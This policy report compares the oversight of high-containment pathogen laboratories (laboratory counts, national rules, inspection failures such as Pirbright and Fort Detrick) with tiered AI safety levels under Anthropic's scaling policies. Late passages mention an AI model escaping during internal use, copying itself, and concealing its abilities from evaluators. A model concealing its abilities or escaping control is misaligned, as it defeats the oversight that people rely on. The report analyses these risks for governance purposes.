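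Estimates for BSL-3 laboratories are even less certain. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries, 47.1% of them (about 1,650) in the United States. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a US figure of 1,362 for 2008 and explains that the world total is unknown partly because many hospital laboratories work at this level. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for institutions whose scientific papers showed that they had BSL-3 laboratories. This method misses laboratories that test patients' samples but rarely publish, and it found BSL-3 laboratories in only 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*.

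Even that figure has caused confusion. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases and high containment laboratory*, which models pandemic risk, treats the 57 as a count of laboratories and calls it suspiciously close to the 55 operating "BSL-3+" laboratories in the Global BioLabs data. (BSL-3+ laboratories add precautions such as exhaust filters or exit showers to BSL-3, often for work on dangerous bird flu.) If the 57 are countries, the similarity is a coincidence.

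### Growth since 1990

A few countries, mainly Australia, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, have had BSL-4 laboratories for decades, according to *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*. *Oversight Without Obstruction*, drawing on a 2007 GAO report, says the United States had only two before 1990, the Army's at Fort Detrick and the CDC's in Atlanta. It had three more by 2000. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed several people in the United States. By 2007 the country had built, begun or planned ten more BSL-4 laboratories.

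SARS, a new and often fatal coronavirus disease, spread in Asia in 2003. King's College London attributes the steady growth in laboratories since then to SARS and the anthrax letters. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) also cites later outbreaks, including Ebola, Zika and bird flu. Foreign aid supported some of this growth. In 2015, for example, during the West African Ebola epidemic, China helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory. COVID-19 then prompted nine countries to announce 12 new BSL-4 laboratories by early 2023. HSToday reported plans for a combined total of more than 40 new BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories after the pandemic.

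It is hard to say how fast the world total has grown. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 laboratories, which include planned ones, with only 25 about a decade earlier. By that count the number nearly tripled, while counting only the 51 in operation, it roughly doubled. Data from 2010 and 2011 put the earlier total at 38, in which case the number in operation grew by only about a third. George Mason University (2021) reported that at least 20 of about 60 laboratories dated from the previous decade, which suggests an increase somewhere between these estimates.

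### Where governments are building

In early 2023 most of the world's BSL-4 laboratories were in Europe and North America, but most of the new projects were in Asia.

| Region | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 |
| North America | 12 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 |
| South America | 0 | 1 |

India had two laboratories and had announced four more. The other Asian projects were in China, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Taiwan. Some of these laboratories may have opened since, and some governments may have given up their plans.

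In August 2026, the US government was still moving its animal disease laboratory from Plum Island, New York, to a new facility in Kansas (Thierry, 2026, *Build-out continues on state-of-the-art animal disease lab*). The Saskatoon laboratory expects certification in 2027. People have also called for laboratories that no government has yet agreed to build. For example, an opinion article in the Ghanaian Times proposes using gold revenue to pay for a BSL-4 laboratory in Ghana.

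### Whether the rules have kept up

King's College London scored the 27 countries on their rules for biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research, meaning peaceful research that someone could use to cause harm. Twenty-one countries scored high for biosafety, 12 scored high for biosecurity, and only Canada scored high for dual-use research. The table compares Canada with seven other countries that were planning or building BSL-4 laboratories.

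| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| Brazil | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Philippines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Dual-use research gets little attention in countries with BSL-3 laboratories too. Muluneh and colleagues found that 91.6% of these countries had no guidelines for the most worrying kind of dual-use research.

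The national scores depend heavily on what the researchers counted. King's College London awarded points mainly for laws and other binding rules, and none for voluntary guidelines. India did much better in GAO's comparison, which included such guidelines, so it may have sensible guidance that laboratories are not required to follow. Japan, by contrast, scored 38 of 48 points in the King's College London comparison but zero in GAO's, which left out Japan's narrower rules. Neither comparison measured whether laboratories comply.

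King's College London also ranked the 27 countries on quality of government, using measures such as corruption and political freedom, to estimate whether they could enforce their rules. Countries in the upper half had 39 of the 51 operating laboratories but only 8 of the 18 planned or under construction. This shift is a concern, but the ranking is relative, so a country in the lower half is not necessarily badly governed by world standards. King's College London points out that these countries still have time to strengthen their laws before the new laboratories open.

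About three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories with a known location (46 of 62, including planned ones) are in cities, which King's College London defines as places where more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles. A city laboratory is close to hospitals, universities and trained staff, but an infected worker could expose more people there.

### More accidents or better preparation

Filippa Lentzos, who co-founded Global BioLabs, told Medical Brief that more laboratories and more people working with dangerous pathogens mean higher risks. For example, if each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape in any year, the world could expect one escape every 40 years with 25 laboratories and about one every 20 years with 51.

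Some laboratories are riskier than others. Of the 46 BSL-4 laboratories whose size King's College London knew, 22 were smaller than 200 square metres and nine were larger than 1,000. The pandemic risk model therefore multiplies the total floor area of each country's BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories by a figure based on the country's governance score. This is probably better than counting buildings, but it assumes that risk rises in proportion to floor area, and a large laboratory that mostly stores samples may be safer than a small one that infects animals every week.

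Staff experience may matter more than size. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* describes the early BSL-4 scientists as a small, close-knit group whose directors often did research in the laboratory and trained newcomers themselves. Most of the early laboratories had exceptionally good safety records. Rapid expansion makes such training harder to provide because mentors take years to gain experience. Each new laboratory also gives more people access to dangerous pathogens. In the United States alone, 10,639 people had approval to work with select agents in 2010.

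Researchers in countries that plan new laboratories reply that they need the laboratories. According to HSToday, the pandemic exposed a shortage of high-security laboratories in some regions. Africa, where most Ebola outbreaks begin, had only two operating BSL-4 laboratories in 2023, in Gabon and South Africa. A country without a suitable laboratory may have to send samples abroad and wait for results while an outbreak spreads. In *Bundibugyo Ebola Diagnostics and Global Outbreak Preparedness*, a discussion of one type of Ebola, a BSL-4 scientist describes work that includes evaluating vaccines, testing treatments, developing diagnostic tests and training new staff, as well as storing viruses.

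This argument is strong for laboratories in general but weaker for BSL-4. PCR diagnosis usually requires much less containment than growing a virus, as it did for SARS-CoV-2. BSL-4 is for work such as growing live Ebola virus or testing a vaccine in infected animals, and neighbouring countries could share a laboratory for that. A region might sensibly build many modest diagnostic laboratories and one or two BSL-4 laboratories.

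India has tried sharing BSL-3 laboratories across sectors. Separate government departments built laboratories for human, animal and environmental work, and staff capabilities varied, according to *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network of biosafety*. The government has since created a national network in which laboratories can serve several sectors. Two leading institutes have trained staff at 22 laboratories to test samples from people, animals and the environment. This adds capacity more cheaply than building more laboratories, though the government might have needed fewer laboratories if it had planned the network earlier.

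Supporters and critics of building more laboratories both worry about upkeep. The Science for Africa Foundation, which supports more pathogen laboratories on the continent, acknowledges gaps in staffing, finance, spare parts and scheduled audits. Rich regions have similar problems. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* called the long-term sustainability of existing facilities the most urgent issue, while several countries were planning new ones. Governments often pay for laboratories soon after an outbreak, but the filters and fans need maintenance long after public attention fades.

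### Do standards encourage construction?

A published standard could make a BSL-4 laboratory easier to build. A government with no experience can give architects a list of requirements, and a foreign donor can check the design against it. The BSL-4 label may also reassure the public and carry some prestige. But the standard requires airtight rooms, spare fans and years of training, which are expensive, and a regulator can use it to keep an inadequate laboratory closed.

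Standards were probably not the main cause of growth. The United States had only five BSL-4 laboratories in 2000, 16 years after the first BMBL manual, then built or planned ten more within about six years of the anthrax letters. Fear and money explain that timing much better than the manual does, though the manual may still have helped the new projects move quickly once they had funding.

Countries also build without detailed standards. King's College London found 57 BSL-3+ laboratories, operating or planned, although there is no international guidance on what "BSL-3+" means and little evidence that the extra precautions are adequate. According to the Science for Africa Foundation, WHO surveyed 11 African countries in a network of laboratories for dangerous pathogens in 2016 and found that only one had national rules for designing and building BSL-3 laboratories. Many African countries have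 built BSL-3 laboratories anyway, some with foreign expertise. A lack of standards therefore does little to restrain construction and may instead result in worse laboratories.

This evidence is not enough to determine how much standards matter. A better test would compare countries that adopted binding standards early with similar countries that adopted them late, controlling for wealth and recent outbreaks. It would need reliable opening dates, which are missing for some laboratories in the Global BioLabs data. It would also need records of projects that governments abandoned because they could not meet a standard, which lists of existing laboratories omit.

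Biosafety levels specify how to build a laboratory for a given kind of work, but not whether a country needs another one. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* suggested that the United States survey its existing laboratories and assess national needs, perhaps with a ban on further construction until both were complete. A government that wanted only a few AI containment facilities would need a similar limit on construction, because containment tiers alone would allow anyone who met the requirements to build one.

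## What inspections have caught and what they have missed

The rapid growth in high-containment laboratories would be less worrying if inspections reliably made each one safer, but no government has directly tested whether they do. The evidence consists of enforcement figures, accident reports and a few well-investigated failures, all of which depend on what people looked for and chose to report.

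### The Select Agent Program's figures

The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in its latest annual report, which covers 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 (181 approved for BSL-3 work, 8 for BSL-4) |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Institutions starting a corrective action plan | 1 |
| Suspensions and revocations | 0 |
| Referrals for possible fines | 1 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
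| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the institution recovered the missing material in the ninth case. None of the releases made anyone ill.

The report's section on inspection findings doesn't include a count of the serious departures inspectors found. The nearest public figure comes from the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its 2025 inspection reports, which lists two "immediate action observations". The Program reserves these for serious violations that need urgent correction. It issued 164 final reports that year, down from 197 in 2024. A 43-day lapse in government funding probably explains much of the fall.

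The Federal Select Agent Program concludes that most institutions comply with the regulations, and cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence. This conclusion follows only if inspectors find most of the problems. The average inspection in 2018 lasted two and a half days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2020).

### Why a rise in reports can be good news

A "release" in these figures means that someone may have been exposed at work, or that an agent got past a primary barrier such as a safety cabinet. Needlesticks and spills on the laboratory floor both count, so a release is usually much less alarming than it sounds.

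Reports of releases rose from 158 in 2020 to 273 in 2024, but reports can rise even when accidents fall. For example, a group of laboratories might have 100 spills a year and report 20 of them, then have 50 spills a year and report 30 after better training.

The 2020 figure may also be low because the pandemic interrupted a lot of laboratory work. In 2024, 190 of the 273 reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that unexpectedly found a select agent in a patient's sample. The number of such reports depends partly on how many patients are infected, which inspectors can't influence.

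Illnesses are harder to overlook than spills, so they would be a better measure if they were more common. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded one worker who fell ill after an exposure in 2020 and none in 2024, which is too few cases to show a trend.

### The study of 309 infections

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, looked at what goes wrong in laboratories of all kinds. They searched a medical index, two biosafety databases and an outbreak-reporting service for accounts in English, Chinese or German. They found 94 usable reports, which described 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. They also listed 16 escapes of pathogens. (Later accounts sometimes call the 309 "incidents", but one incident can infect many people.)

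The study attributes 69.3% of the infections to procedural error. This category includes confirmed and suspected cases of poor technique, inadequate training and the wrong protective equipment. Needlesticks, counted separately, caused another 7.4%.

The result depends heavily on one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. It infected 154 of the 309 people, and the study attributes 150 of those cases to procedural error. Most of these cases came from one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Without this bacterium, the share of infections due to procedural error falls to about 41%. Risk group 2 pathogens caused 81% of infections, so the study mostly describes laboratories with far fewer engineering controls than BSL-3 requires.

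The study's list of causes for infections has no entry for failed equipment or ventilation, so an infection from a faulty cabinet might be listed under "unknown". For the 16 escapes, Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten to procedural error and one to engineering, and state no cause for the other five. They also cite an earlier survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories that found technical or equipment failures in most incidents, alongside poor practice.

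Published reports are an incomplete sample. Harper and Ross (2023), in *Lab accidents and biocontainment breaches*, note that many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, later found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice as many as the earlier search found, and three extra years are unlikely to account for the difference, so the earlier search probably missed a good number.

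If engineering controls work well, most of the accidents that remain will be human errors, so a high share of human error doesn't mean regulators should spend less effort on walls and fans. The study can't show how many infections the engineering prevented.

Checks on buildings can also prevent trouble before any pathogen arrives. Chilson (2026) describes a federal audit of the new animal disease laboratory in Kansas in *Manhattan’s $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational*. The Department of Agriculture had accepted the building without a complete commissioning report, and fixing the outstanding problems cost the department $75.8 million. The two laboratories meant for the most dangerous diseases were still not in use, so this management failure came to light before they held anything dangerous.

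The study does give regulators good reason to look harder at how people work. Experiments with fluorescent dye, which Garbuglia and colleagues cite, found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps. An inspector who watched 100 steps would expect to see fewer than three errors, perhaps none, and might miss even those without the dye.

### Pirbright, 2007

In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the wild, but manufacturers still used it to make vaccine. A publicly funded research institute and a commercial vaccine maker shared a site nearby, and investigators concluded that contaminated waste water had probably leaked from the site's old, damaged drains. This is the only escape that Blacksell and colleagues attribute to engineering.

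Engineers know how to find leaking drains. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site and had discussed its ageing drains with the institute and the company, but work on the drains had not gone ahead by the time of the leak.

Defra was also a major customer of the institute. It could have made new drains a condition of the licence, but that would have imposed costs and delays on research it relied on, which gave it a reason not to insist. An official review led by Bill Callaghan questioned this combination of roles and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over inspection, which it later did. Nobody has shown that the conflict of interest caused the delay, and an independent regulator might also have let an argument about money drag on.

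### Fort Detrick, 2019

The best-documented case of inspectors finding a problem and acting on it is at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water failed after a flood. The institute switched to chemical treatment, which required many changes to its infrastructure, procedures and working practices, according to *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (Army Times, 2019).

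The Program knew about the failure almost immediately. Emails that CDC later released show that a small team of inspectors planned to arrive on 21 May 2018 to gather information. The suspension came 14 months later, on 18 July 2019, after an inspection that June. According to Maryland Matters, the grounds included staff not following local procedures, lapsed periodic retraining, and a new waste water system that did not meet the Program's standards. An institute spokeswoman told Research Professional News that CDC had cited both mechanical issues and human error.

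The inspectors caught procedural failures that had grown out of an engineering change. The replacement system made the work more complicated, and the staff had not fully adapted to it. Testing only the treatment tanks would not have revealed these failures.

After the suspension, the institute could resume some work in November 2019 but did not regain its full registration until 27 March 2020, more than eight months after losing it. The U.S. Army says there was never any risk to staff or the public, and that nobody detected an infectious agent outside the containment areas. The inspectors may have prevented an accident, or they may have halted valuable research over faults that would never have hurt anyone. Outsiders can't easily judge which, because CDC declined to give its reasons for the suspension, citing national security.

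Other suspensions are even harder to assess. USDA's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a letter released with the institution's name blacked out, suspended a laboratory four weeks after a four-day inspection. It cited failures in seven areas, including security, biosafety, training and records. As at Fort Detrick, many of the failures were in how people ran the laboratory.

### The CDC, 2014

CDC helps run the Select Agent Program and has its own laboratories that handle select agents. In January 2014 one of its BSL-3 laboratories contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain, then sent the mixture to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. In June, staff at another CDC laboratory failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly before passing them to colleagues. Nobody fell ill in either case.

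That July, people clearing out a Food and Drug Administration cold room on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in boxes dated between 1946 and 1964.

Inspectors discovered none of these problems. The laboratory that received the flu samples noticed the contamination, CDC staff saw anthrax growing where nothing should have grown, and the smallpox vials turned up during a move. Inspections are poorly suited to finding problems like these. Airflow tests can't reveal a faulty method of killing bacteria, and inspectors who visit registered rooms won't find vials stored in an unregistered one.

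An inspector could have asked for data proving that the method for killing the anthrax worked. In 2015, it emerged that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground had also shipped live anthrax after failing to kill it completely, which showed that the weakness was wider.

CDC both regulated laboratories and ran laboratories that were regulated, which raised the same question as Defra's position. The Department of Agriculture took the lead in inspecting CDC's laboratories, which removed the most obvious conflict, but the two agencies still ran the Program together. GAO concluded in 2017 that the Program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. After the 2014 failures, CDC reviewed its own half of the Program, and some laboratories told it that inspectors varied in their skills and approach. The Program then began publishing annual reports, starting with figures for 2015.

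### Is the Program worth its cost?

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the Program as a possible model for regulating AI and concludes that it has probably made the United States safer. According to the paper, no nationwide rules covered the use of these agents before the Program existed. From 2003 to 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, the Program suspended or revoked ten registrations. Between 2014 and 2021, it refused eight of the 20 proposals that met its definition of a restricted experiment. Three former CDC officials with long experience of the Program told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration worked well.

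They also found that the Program handles newly engineered pathogens poorly because it regulates a list of known agents, and that it has mostly reacted to past attacks instead of anticipating new risks.

The rules have also burdened research. One of the former officials, now a senior manager at a regulated laboratory, said that a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. In 2024 the Program approved an application it had received in 2019. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Another interviewee knew a professor who avoided select agents because of the paperwork. Still, Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe the evidence that the Program has held back research as contradictory.

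A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the burden adds little safety. Ten suspensions or revocations in 14 years, among roughly 300 institutions, is about one per 400 institution-years of registration. Each one shows that inspectors found violations, but not that an accident would have followed. The three interviewees had all worked for the regulator. FBI checks kept 18 people away from select agents in 2024, but seven of them failed because of their immigration status, which is weak evidence that they would have misused a pathogen. Delaying a vaccine can also lead to deaths that biosafety reports don't count.

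Defenders of the Program can reply that enforcement figures leave out deterrence, such as when a laboratory repairs an alarm because inspectors might arrive unannounced. The Program may also have reduced risk by reducing the number of institutions that hold dangerous agents, since 105 gave up their registrations between 2015 and 2024. Those that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, though the rules may have influenced that judgment.

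The eight refused experiments are probably the best evidence in the Program's favour, because officials stopped specific work that they considered dangerous. However, they did so by reviewing proposals, not by inspecting laboratories. The case for routine inspection depends more on a deterrent effect that nobody has measured.

### Judging inspection without a comparison group

The United States requires every laboratory that keeps select agents to register, so there are no similar uninspected laboratories to compare with inspected ones when measuring the effect of inspection.

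Comparing registered with unregistered laboratories in the 2024 figures doesn't isolate the effect of inspections. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, and registered laboratories for 69. But a hospital technician often handles a select agent on an open bench without knowing what it is, while staff at a registered laboratory know what they have and wear protective gear. That difference would exist even if the Program never inspected anyone.

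The Program's safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. No one outside a regulated laboratory is known to have fallen ill from its work with select agents since the Program began in 2003. But if such cases occurred once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing none in the 22 years to the end of 2024. The record therefore suggests that frequent escapes are unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the system is very safe or only moderately safe, or how much of the safety comes from inspection.

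Changes to the list of select agents might provide a fairer comparison. When an agent comes off the list, the same laboratories can keep using it without federal inspections. But they also no longer have to report releases, so the accident data stop when the inspections do. A government could keep the reporting requirement for a few years after delisting an agent and see whether accidents increased.

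Two teams could estimate how many faults inspectors miss by inspecting the same laboratory separately and comparing their lists. If one team found 20 faults, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the second team would have caught half of the faults the first team found. If it also caught half of all the faults, its 15 suggest a total of about 30, of which the two teams together missed about five. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to notice the same obvious faults and overlook the same subtle ones.

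The Program could also choose at random which laboratories receive extra unannounced visits. Serious accidents are too rare for a trial among 230 institutions to show whether the visits reduce them, so researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as lapsed training or broken alarms. They would also need separate evidence that fixing those failures prevents infections.

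## How AI systems and experiments could be sorted into tiers

Inspectors judge a pathogen laboratory against the biosafety level of its work, so a government that wanted to inspect AI facilities in the same way would first need a method for assigning AI work to levels. The best-known attempt is the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic has since stopped defining the upper levels, for reasons that would also cause problems for a government scheme.

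### The 2023 levels

The policy concerned catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely having one. For example, someone might steal the model, or it might escape while the company was using it internally. Each level had safeguards for both kinds of risk.

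| Level | Models | Containment safeguards | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 abilities | Training to refuse harmful requests; rules for users; channels for reporting flaws |
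| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists, and make theft expensive for states | Experts try to extract dangerous help and fail; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs the next set of safeguards. ASL-3 had two thresholds. One was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The other was a 50% success rate on tasks that tested whether a model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its training. If the model had passed the threshold,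 the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Models improve between tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and to leave a sixfold safety margin. If the test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6, a model that just fails to trigger it at 0.99 units will be tested again before it reaches 4. The plan relied on the sixfold margin being accurate, but a year later Anthropic conceded that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, and it dropped the figure.

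Anthropic intended "ASL-3" to name a set of safeguards, as "BSL-3" does, although people also spoke of "ASL-3 models". The model's underlying ability determined the level, and in this respect the thresholds resemble risk groups. Testers were supposed to disregard any training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, because a thief could almost certainly undo it for less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

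The company also saw that the comparison with biosafety failed at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems nobody had built. It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3.

### ASL-3 in practice

By May 2025 Anthropic had separate thresholds for different kinds of ability. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

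Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that month, to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined whether the model needed the extra protection, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. It also installed classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons information.

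Anthropic could be cautious because it had already designed the safeguards. It could not do the same for ASL-4. In its 2025 policy, the company listed abilities that would call for ASL-4 and stated that ASL-4 security should prevent theft by states, but left the details to a future update. Two months earlier, it had also withdrawn its general promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the biosafety levels.

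### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and still uses the level names for existing safeguards, but it no longer lists the safeguards that future levels will require. Instead, it recommends that every leading developer whose models cross a threshold make "a strong argument" that those models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to stop work if it could not keep risks acceptable by itself. In exchange, it began to publish safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

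Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The second reason would be much weaker under a law that bound every developer.

The first reason resembles WHO's case against fixed biosafety levels. The new policy also has the same drawback as WHO's manual, because outsiders have to judge an argument instead of checking a list. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. But WHO kept detailed requirements for maximum containment and gave laboratories discretion at lower levels of risk, whereas Anthropic has specific controls for today's models and open-ended arguments for more dangerous ones. Although this is understandable,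 because WHO could describe maximum-containment laboratories that already worked, it leaves developers the most discretion over the most dangerous models.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* show how hard it is to write even one threshold. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 (July 2026) revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An inspector could not check the second condition by testing a model, because it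 depends on how fast the whole field is moving and why.

### Levels that nobody has designed

Williams and Freund analyse Anthropic's rewritten policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They were worried at first, mainly because the company had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it removed, so the old policy protected people less than it appeared to. Their remaining concerns include the effect on the 11 other companies with similar frameworks, which may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

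Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is less of a problem for pathogen laboratories, because scientists elsewhere have usually agreed on a pathogen's risk group before a laboratory orders a sample. An AI developer usually classifies its own model after spending a great deal of money on it.

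Vaniver was an early critic of the undefined levels in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a forum post about the 2023 version. Vaniver praised much of the policy, but feared that it might handle the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well, give everyone the impression that the system worked, and then fail at the next move. A commenter with experience of BSL-3 laboratories replied that the biosafety comparison was good, but objected that the commitments were voluntary, so policymakers could point to them without managing any real risk.

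An undefined top level is more dangerous in a company's policy than it would be in a licensing law, because the company will be under commercial pressure to build the next model whether or not the safeguards exist. A government could ban work at a level until someone has designed and tested its safeguards, which is close to what the prohibition proposals imply.

### Biosafety criteria applied to AI

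Assessors choose a biosafety level based on how severe a disease is, how it spreads, whether there is a treatment, and what work the laboratory plans to do. Writers on AI safety forums have suggested AI counterparts for several of these criteria, and Anthropic's policies contain others.

**Severity.** The AI counterpart to the severity of a disease is the harm a model could cause or help someone cause, and Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe gives rough numbers for that harm. Models are harder to grade than pathogens because a pathogen causes a limited range of diseases, which doctors can observe, whereas a general model might be useless for making weapons and excellent at breaking into computers. A single severity grade would have to reflect the model's most dangerous ability, which assessors could easily overlook. Separate grades for each kind of harm, like Anthropic's separate thresholds,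 are more informative but don't produce a simple scale from 1 to 4.

One suggestion is to measure a model's transmissibility, meaning whether it can copy itself and how quickly. Anthropic tried this in 2023, when it made early signs of self-replication a trigger for ASL-3. In October 2024 it downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it had decided that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. A model can also spread if a person copies its weights, even if it can't copy itself. That risk depends on the facility's security and on how many people want the model, so a measure based on the model alone would miss it.

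**Available treatment.** Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a model might move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved, much as a good vaccine could move a virus to a lower risk group. Vaniver agreed, but objected to also moving a model down because dangerous information had become more widely available, since a company could then benefit from information its own model was leaking. Anthropic did exclude information from other companies' models, to avoid a race to the bottom. This criterion has a bigger weakness, which is that a defence usually works against only one kind of attack. Software companies can repair a flaw that a model finds, but nobody has a reliable way to recall stolen weights.

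Of the biosafety criteria, the nature of the work carries over best to AI, because researchers can run both safe and dangerous experiments with the same model, as they can with the same virus. Assessors can also read the plan for an experiment before it starts, but they cannot read off a model's abilities in the same way.

### Abilities that testers have to discover

Microbiologists know most of the relevant properties of the pathogens they handle, because doctors have seen their effects on patients. They know much less about new or engineered pathogens, which is why regulators have so much trouble with them. Every new AI model presents the same problem, because its developers don't program its abilities one by one and have to test it to find out what it can do.

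Tests can easily miss an ability. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, but these techniques can make a large difference. For example, if a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt might place the model well below a threshold, even though an attacker could keep trying if they were able to recognise a success.

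Vaniver argues more generally that tests can prove that an ability is present but not that it is absent. Another forum user replied that developers who look for the early signs of a particular ability should be able to find them, and that more sensitive tests would help. That may be right for abilities people have thought of, but it is less reassuring if the model can interfere with the test. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might understand its situation well enough to conceal its abilities.

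A model's abilities also change after testing. Developers can train it further, connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test for such improvements every three months, but later changed the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

AI capabilities can change a lot in six months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. It has found that this length doubles within months. In May 2025, Anthropic's early-warning sign for automated AI research was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Two doublings would take a model from two-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

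Longer tasks make testing slower and more expensive. To confirm that a task takes a skilled person three days, testers have to pay people to spend three days on it, and they need many such tasks. Simpler tests stop being useful once models do well on them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the best model in 2020 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a leading model in 2025 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that makes no mistakes can't score much above 93%, and testers can no longer use the exam to tell the best models apart.

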